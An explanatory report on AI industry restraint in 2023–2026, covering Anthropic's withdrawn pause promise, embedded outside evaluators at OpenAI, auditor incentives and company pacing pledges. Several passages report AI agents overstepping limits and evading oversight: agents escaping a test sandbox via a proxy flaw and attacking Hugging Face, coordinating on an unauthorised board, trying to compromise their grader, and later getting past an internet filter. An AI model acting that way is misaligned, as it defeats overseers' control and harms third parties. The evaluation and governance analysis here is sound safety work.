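Rivals that have not signed the clause can offer investors a larger share of any winnings. To keep signatories competitive, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributors in shares and letting the company sell new shares with a prior claim on the profits. The new shares would help the company raise money but would also restore much of the prize for the new investors. Bova and colleagues' rule that the clause applies only when everyone has signed avoids the problem, but it gives each competitor a veto. A company so far ahead that it could win with full safety anyway is the most likely to use that veto, because in their model it gains nothing from the clause and gives up part of its prize.

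## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Unlike a windfall clause, which costs a company nothing until it has won the race, a promise to pause may cause the company to lose. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 without waiting for any rival to do the same, and withdrew it in February 2026.

### The promise of 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed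 to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

Anthropic planned to test for the next level at least every three months, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached the abilities that worried the company. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training.

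Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It refused to treat a model as less dangerous just because rivals' models were equally dangerous, since that could start a race to the bottom. It would loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. But its board could rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

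Anthropic soon widened the exception for emergencies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the change to a footnote in the policy's second version, of October 2024. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Yet the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

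### What version 3.0 put in its place

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep at least its level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and set public safety goals that are "not hard commitments". Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry.

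An appendix lists the situations in which rivals' conduct affects what Anthropic promises. A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
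| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay if the race is close and at least one serious competitor is careless, which is also when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader likewise takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks if all teams know each other's capabilities.

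Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force in July, also says that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It did pause in November, when it delayed training its next model by six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. But rivals cannot count on Anthropic to pause, because it has only said it would consider doing so.

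### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

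In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. The first is that it could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The second reason is that American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and regulation was slow to arrive. The third is that a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

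Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A bonus for having few safety incidents has the same weakness, since it gives people a reason not to report them.

Anthropic says the promise forced it to build better filters against weapons-related requests and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within months. Such policies were easy to copy as long as nobody had to stop. Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. It therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it required a large sacrifice.

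Critics mostly object to how Anthropic presented the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that Habryka nevertheless thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he believes a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, especially if it gained goodwill and recruits by making it.

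Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, disputes that Anthropic broke a promise. In the post that started the discussion, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Thezvi replies that the old exception applied only if a rival crossed a threshold first, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to cross it.

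Evan Hubinger of Anthropic once insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He now says the strategy always depended on governments turning such policies into law, which he considers extremely unlikely. On this account, Anthropic was betting that regulation would arrive before its promise began to hurt the company. That makes the withdrawal easier to understand, but a rival in 2023 would have needed to know about the bet to judge how long Anthropic's restraint would last.

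Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not have kept, and they had already doubted that it would pause. They still fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause that hurt Anthropic would also have been a credible signal that it believed its own warnings. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk while defending a release is a weaker signal, and Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. However, the new policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

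### OpenAI's exception and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, although OpenAI itself decides whether it meets that condition.

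The most widely shared promise dates from May 2024, when 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. If it could not keep risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments make no exception for a company whose rivals are careless, but they let each company set its own thresholds and include no penalty for a breach.

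Many signatories were lax even about the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, had only a draft ready for Paris. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such frameworks by March 2026, which would leave at least eight of the 20 signatories without one. Anthropic's new policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model at all. The duty to publish a framework has fared better, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to write versions of it into law.

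### When a conditional promise works

In the stag hunt from the first section, a developer that holds back gets 5 if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. A developer that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 1 if the rival races too. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the rival is more than 1/3 likely to hold back. With four rivals, any one of whom can spoil the result, the chance that all four hold back must be above 1/3. If the four are equally likely to hold back and decide independently, each must be at least 76 per cent likely to do so.

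Suppose the company has one rival and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will hold back. The company can then expect 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 from an unconditional promise to hold back, slightly less than the 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 from racing. If it can watch its rival and then match it, it can expect 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. Making its restraint conditional protects the company from being exploited, so it can offer restraint to a rival it does not trust.

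Such a promise also changes the rival's choice, because the rival can no longer race against a company that holds back. Let h be the probability that the promiser notices the rival's restraint and keeps its word. The rival gets 1 by racing and an expected 5 × h by holding back.

| Game | Chance of restraint needed without a promise | Chance h needed with a conditional promise |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Above 1/3 | Above 1/5 |
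| Prisoner's dilemma | No chance is high enough | Above 1/3 |

A conditional promise can therefore produce cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a rival that holds back expects 3 × h. But once the rival has held back, the promiser would get 5 by breaking its word and 3 by keeping it, so something has to bind the promiser. In the stag hunt, the promiser gets more by keeping its promise.

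The calculation assumes that somebody moves first. Two companies that promise to match each other can race forever without breaking their promises if both are already racing, while the same promises keep them holding back if that is how they started. Williams and Freund describe this kind of difference between the second and third versions of Anthropic's policy. The second started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if a rival was careless. The third starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen only if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

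The promiser must also be able to tell when a rival is holding back. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. If it demanded so much proof that it recognised a rival's restraint only 15 per cent of the time, the rival's expected payoff from holding back in the stag hunt would be 0.75, less than it would get by racing. A company that wants to keep racing has a reason to demand that much proof.

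### When rules help and when promises do

Some dangers may not justify a promise or a rule at all. *To regulate or not*, a 2020 journal article by Han and colleagues, describes the model behind the race experiment. It examines when competition leads companies to take more risk than is good for them as a group. In the model, companies that skip safety are faster by a factor s but risk a setback. A behaviour spreads if it earns more on average than the other in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe companies.

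The table applies their formulas to a short race for a large prize, with s = 1.5. A payoff of 1 means winning the whole prize at the safe pace, and a faster win has a payoff above 1.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Lone unsafe company | Lone safe company | Both unsafe | What spreads | A rule that requires safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | Unsafe | Harms the companies |
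| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | Unsafe | Helps |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 | Unsafe | Helps |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | Safe | Is unnecessary |

A rule helps when the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or from 33 to 78 per cent here. Below that range, companies are better off if they all take the risk. Above it, safe behaviour spreads without a rule. Han and colleagues also find that when the prize is far away, policy should encourage more risk-taking under some conditions. All these conclusions are based only on the companies' payoffs. If a setback also harms the public, a rule becomes worthwhile at lower risks.

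A regulator who doesn't know the risk might therefore punish speed that does no harm. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and colleagues let companies choose whether to sign a safety agreement, and punish only those that sign and then break it. At a risk of 20 per cent, companies prefer to stay out and race, which suits them all. At 50 per cent they prefer to sign, because joint safety is worth 0.5 to each and joint racing only 0.375. A company that broke the agreement while the other kept it would get 0.75, so the sanction must exceed 0.25 to deter it. If the company expects the other to cheat too, the sanction must exceed 0.375. Han and colleagues find that voluntary commitments with sanctions, whether imposed by peers or an institution, give socially beneficial results in all the short races they consider.

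Anthropic's promise was voluntary too, but no other company had signed it and nobody could fine Anthropic for breaking it. The main penalty was a loss of trust among people who had believed the promise. Anthropic also changed the terms before it had a model that would have required it to either pause or break the promise, so even an outside body with the power to punish a breach could not have penalized it for one.

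## Outside evaluators inside the AI companies

Because Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, outsiders mostly have to take its word that its safeguards are adequate. The deterrence condition is p × F ≥ G, where p is the probability that somebody detects a defection, F is the sanction, and G is the gain from defecting. An outside audit raises p, but it does not change G or, by itself, increase F.

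If outsiders notice one careless release in five, the sanction must be at least G/0.2, or 5 times the gain. If an auditor raises the chance of detection to four in five, a sanction of G/0.8, or 1.25 times the gain, is enough. In the first section's example of an early release worth $50 million, the fine needed falls from $250 million to $62.5 million. Courts are more likely to impose the smaller fine, and companies are more likely to be able to pay it.

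The effect depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to see. Suppose the auditor catches 90 per cent of the violations in the projects it examines, but examines only a quarter of them, and outsiders notice 20 per cent of all violations without its help. The chance of detection rises to 38 per cent, and the sanction needed to deter a violation falls to about 2.6 times the gain. But this assumes that the company doesn't know which quarter the auditor will examine. If it does know, it can break the rules in the other three quarters, where the sanction still has to be 5 times the gain.

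Audits also catch mistakes. A company that has misjudged a risk will often want to correct the error once an outsider points it out, and in that case no sanction is needed.

### From the finished model to the training run

Until recently, AI companies often let outsiders test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, considers this too late. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development.

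It gives three general reasons for starting sooner. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, models may notice they are being tested. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that they may then behave differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

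Some companies had already let outsiders see more than the final version of a model. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, examined whole companies instead of single models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. They also decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

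An embedded evaluator works inside the company. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

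OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The exercise was therefore more useful to OpenAI, which could fix the flaws, than to outsiders trying to judge whether OpenAI was careful.

### The pledges of September

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for pacing, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to admit evaluators and give them the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research welcomed these pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence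 on companies' decisions.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter that spelled out what a credible arrangement would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. No frontier developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
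- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company can remove only certain sensitive information, within a time limit.
- The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
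- Evaluators have access "equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees", except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The last condition includes private conversations with staff and access to the systems, tools and offices that senior employees use for similar assessments. This standard is demanding, but it is roughly what the companies' own pledges implied.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and it is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge because an auditor can assess a company's controls without seeing everything an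 employee sees.

### The agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. The details in the table come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and from the announcement as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

| Organisation | What it examines | Scope and results |
|---|---|---|
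| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A second assessment, of the monitors, is planned |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
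| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. METR can sample versions of the model saved during this stage, read records of the model's behaviour and set its own priorities, but only for the chosen run.

The agreement with Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting their safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI provides relevant code, data and training records, and lets Apollo query unfinished versions of models. UA.News reports that this access covers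 only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable.

Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. OpenAI also requires a record of formal conversations, and the evaluators work on OpenAI's equipment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

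OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer. Apollo calls this right to describe the limits of its work essential. It may be the most valuable of the terms for readers, because a report that states what could not be checked is much better than one that omits the subject.

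Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If readers treat every refusal as bad news, OpenAI has a reason to confirm anything harmless. But if OpenAI often refuses for legitimate security reasons, readers cannot tell which refusals indicate a problem.

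### How far this falls short of "employee-like access"

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI's announcement ties the agreements to the White House Accord and does not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is retreating from it. As he says, the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, but the Accord requires less than the pledge.

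Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reports her comments, also says that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report misconduct is unlikely to speak up under those conditions.

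OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The companies have a real reason to be careful. CNA cites a Reuters report that they fear evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals, and a company that admits evaluators before its competitors do takes on this risk alone. This fear is a good reason to keep devices in the building, but a weaker reason to choose which safety researchers may speak to an evaluator who can already read source code.

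The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If he is right, Apollo could study whether that part of training rewards subversion but would have little evidence on what happens when OpenAI uses its models internally. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

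Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company initially planned to give. According to Infobae, Chen said the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, including transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions during the talks. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell how restrictive OpenAI has been. Transluce had already said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

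Inconclusive reports can weaken deterrence. If a finding of carelessness hurts a company much more than a finding of "unable to determine", a careless company does best to restrict the evaluators' access, and the audit hardly raises p. To prevent this, customers, investors or regulators would have to treat obstruction as severely as the violation it might conceal.

### The dismissed employees, and the other companies

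OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. Korbak said the company had overpromised "employee-like access" and wanted to withdraw the promise quietly.

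Boise State Public Radio reports the dismissals without giving OpenAI's reason for them, so they are not proof of retaliation. Employees who see a colleague lose his job after working closely with evaluators may still become less candid, whatever the reason for his dismissal. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but that condition does not mention the employees who help them.

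Anthropic proposed embedded evaluation first, but OpenAI appears to have been the first to put it into practice, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Google has gone less far in public. The Forum's letter cites a post by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, among the companies' calls for embedded evaluators, and Google signed the Accord, but neither the post nor the Accord gives a particular evaluator access to a particular system. OpenAI attracts most of the criticism partly because it has published terms that critics can examine.

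### What happened when auditors no longer depended on the firms

Evaluators have incentives too. An auditor that a company chooses may lose future work by reporting a violation. Suppose that this work is worth V, that an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing it by q, and that a false favourable report has a chance b of being exposed, at a cost of L to the auditor. Honesty pays if

b × L ≥ q × V.

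If V is $1 million and q is one half, an honest report costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If a false report has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor at least $5 million to offset that loss. If the company cannot influence who gets the next contract, q is zero and any chance of exposure is enough to deter a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this idea in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who commonly reported emissions just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements found that 59 per cent did, so more than half of the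 favourable reports were false.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, which is called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

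Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the change was not simply due to better auditors. Plants in the reformed group also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest reduction relative to how much emissions vary among plants. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

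The reform introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each contributed. It does show that the same profession can produce mostly useless or mostly reliable reports depending on who hires and pays its members.

| Feature | Gujarat | Embedded evaluation at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Random assignment | OpenAI selected all four organisations |
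| Payment | Fixed fee from a central pool, later with a reward for accuracy | The Forum asks for secure funding and for pay that does not depend on findings |
| Independent repetition | Back-checks of a random sample | No direct counterpart, but Apollo and METR appear to study the same training run |
| Who receives the findings | The regulator | OpenAI, and the public after redactions |
| What the auditor measures | Emissions, against a legal limit | Claims about a model's behaviour, without a legal limit |
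| Who can punish | The regulator | Nobody under the Accord or the published terms |

The AI arrangements therefore have few of the features that changed the auditors' behaviour in Gujarat. The first difference is probably the most important. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company may depend on it, because the evaluator needs the company's permission to study unreleased models. For such an evaluator, V is mostly the value of future access.

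Goodfire has another possible conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He takes the refusal as a good sign about its motives, but thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. Since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, Goodfire may well make the models safer without making outsiders more likely to learn of a defection.

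There is also evidence that dependence on OpenAI has not stopped the evaluators from criticising it publicly. Apollo did so during the pilot, and Transluce said that its access fell short. Gujarat's auditors had little reason to speak out in this way. AI evaluators need researchers, donors and governments to regard them as honest, so a false report would do them serious harm if it were exposed.

AI companies could copy parts of the Gujarat reform without a new law. Several developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators from an approved list. Random assignment would be difficult because few organisations have the necessary skills, and an evaluator who specialises in deception cannot easily replace one who specialises in biological weapons. Back-checks would be easier. A second team could repeat a random selection of the first team's tests on the same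 saved versions of the model, without telling the company in advance which tests it would repeat.

### What better detection leaves undone

Even an evaluator with full access can only report what it finds. If exposure wipes out only half of what a company gained by cutting corners, the company still benefits from defecting when p is 1. A frontier developer that is exposed mostly loses the trust of customers, staff and investors, and faces whatever action a government decides to take on the information. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. In Gujarat, too, the regulator, not the auditors, could punish the plants.

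Auditors also need a standard to apply. Two honest auditors with good instruments should agree on whether a plant exceeds a numerical limit on particulates, but no comparable limit exists for the risk that a model will subvert its developers. Apollo Research proposes that evaluators test the safety claims a developer makes. Evaluators would then have something definite to confirm or refute, but a developer could choose modest claims that are easy to support, pass every audit, and still take more risk than the parties would jointly choose.

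The evaluators' remit limits what they can do about racing. Their access to internal models could shorten the time before rivals learn of a secret advance, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a shorter delay helps firms keep to a slower pace. But OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, not on how fast its models are improving.

Much defection is public anyway. Companies announce their new models and data centres, and Anthropic published the policy in which it withdrew its promise to pause. Critics could compare OpenAI's November terms with Altman's pledge within days because both were public. OpenAI faced criticism for the difference but no penalty under the Accord. Under a voluntary agreement, a company can break its commitments if it is willing to accept the criticism, whereas statutes that require audits can also impose fines for such failures.

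## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, and about nine weeks later the leaders of four rival developers endorsed slower development. No law or signed agreement required them to slow down. The following months tested how far companies will restrain themselves when most of them say publicly that they want to.

### From the Hugging Face attack to a call for restraint

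OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. About 95 per cent of them ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a briefing on pacing agreements by the law firm Holland & Knight. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives OpenAI's account of how the agents escaped. They exploited an unknown flaw in a proxy server, gained extra privileges, reached a machine with internet access and concluded that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

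*Pacing the frontier*, the employees' statement of the same month, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not call for a pause. Some signatories had real power over their companies' plans, including Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories disagreed about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools themselves before the government stepped in.

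On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that a swarm as misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

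Tens of thousands of people had already signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, but no company paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

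Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the endorsements arrived within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their call would otherwise look like a bid to capture the regulators.

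Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, because precautions such as monitoring have significant costs. None of the four leaders said how fast progress should be.

### Who slowed down, and why

The table lists the main pauses and delays. The OpenAI entries come from its post *Path to Astra* (2026), Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and a Reuters report of September 2026. The Anthropic entries come from its post of 31 August, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

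| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
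| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no end date | An agent in training had got past an internet filter |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment |
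| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Misuse |
| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to help build stronger ones | 14 days for each model | Time for people to study the model first |

OpenAI's pauses all followed an incident or a bad test result of its own. A company has selfish reasons to stop after an accident, since it has to find the fault and a second accident could hurt it more than the first. It would stop even if it knew its rivals would carry on. Such pauses may prevent a good deal of harm, but they are little evidence of whether companies will cooperate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about the summer's temporary slowdowns, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

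OpenAI gave up a planned release as part of its restraint, and Altman said that the company would also forgo selling shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, is the clearest case of a pause that did not follow an accident. Amodei announced it on 30 November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He said that no particular incident had caused it, that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, and that he hoped its measures would be useful to others. The essay also describes how such an example could spread. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down,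 which then become much more interested in the practice.

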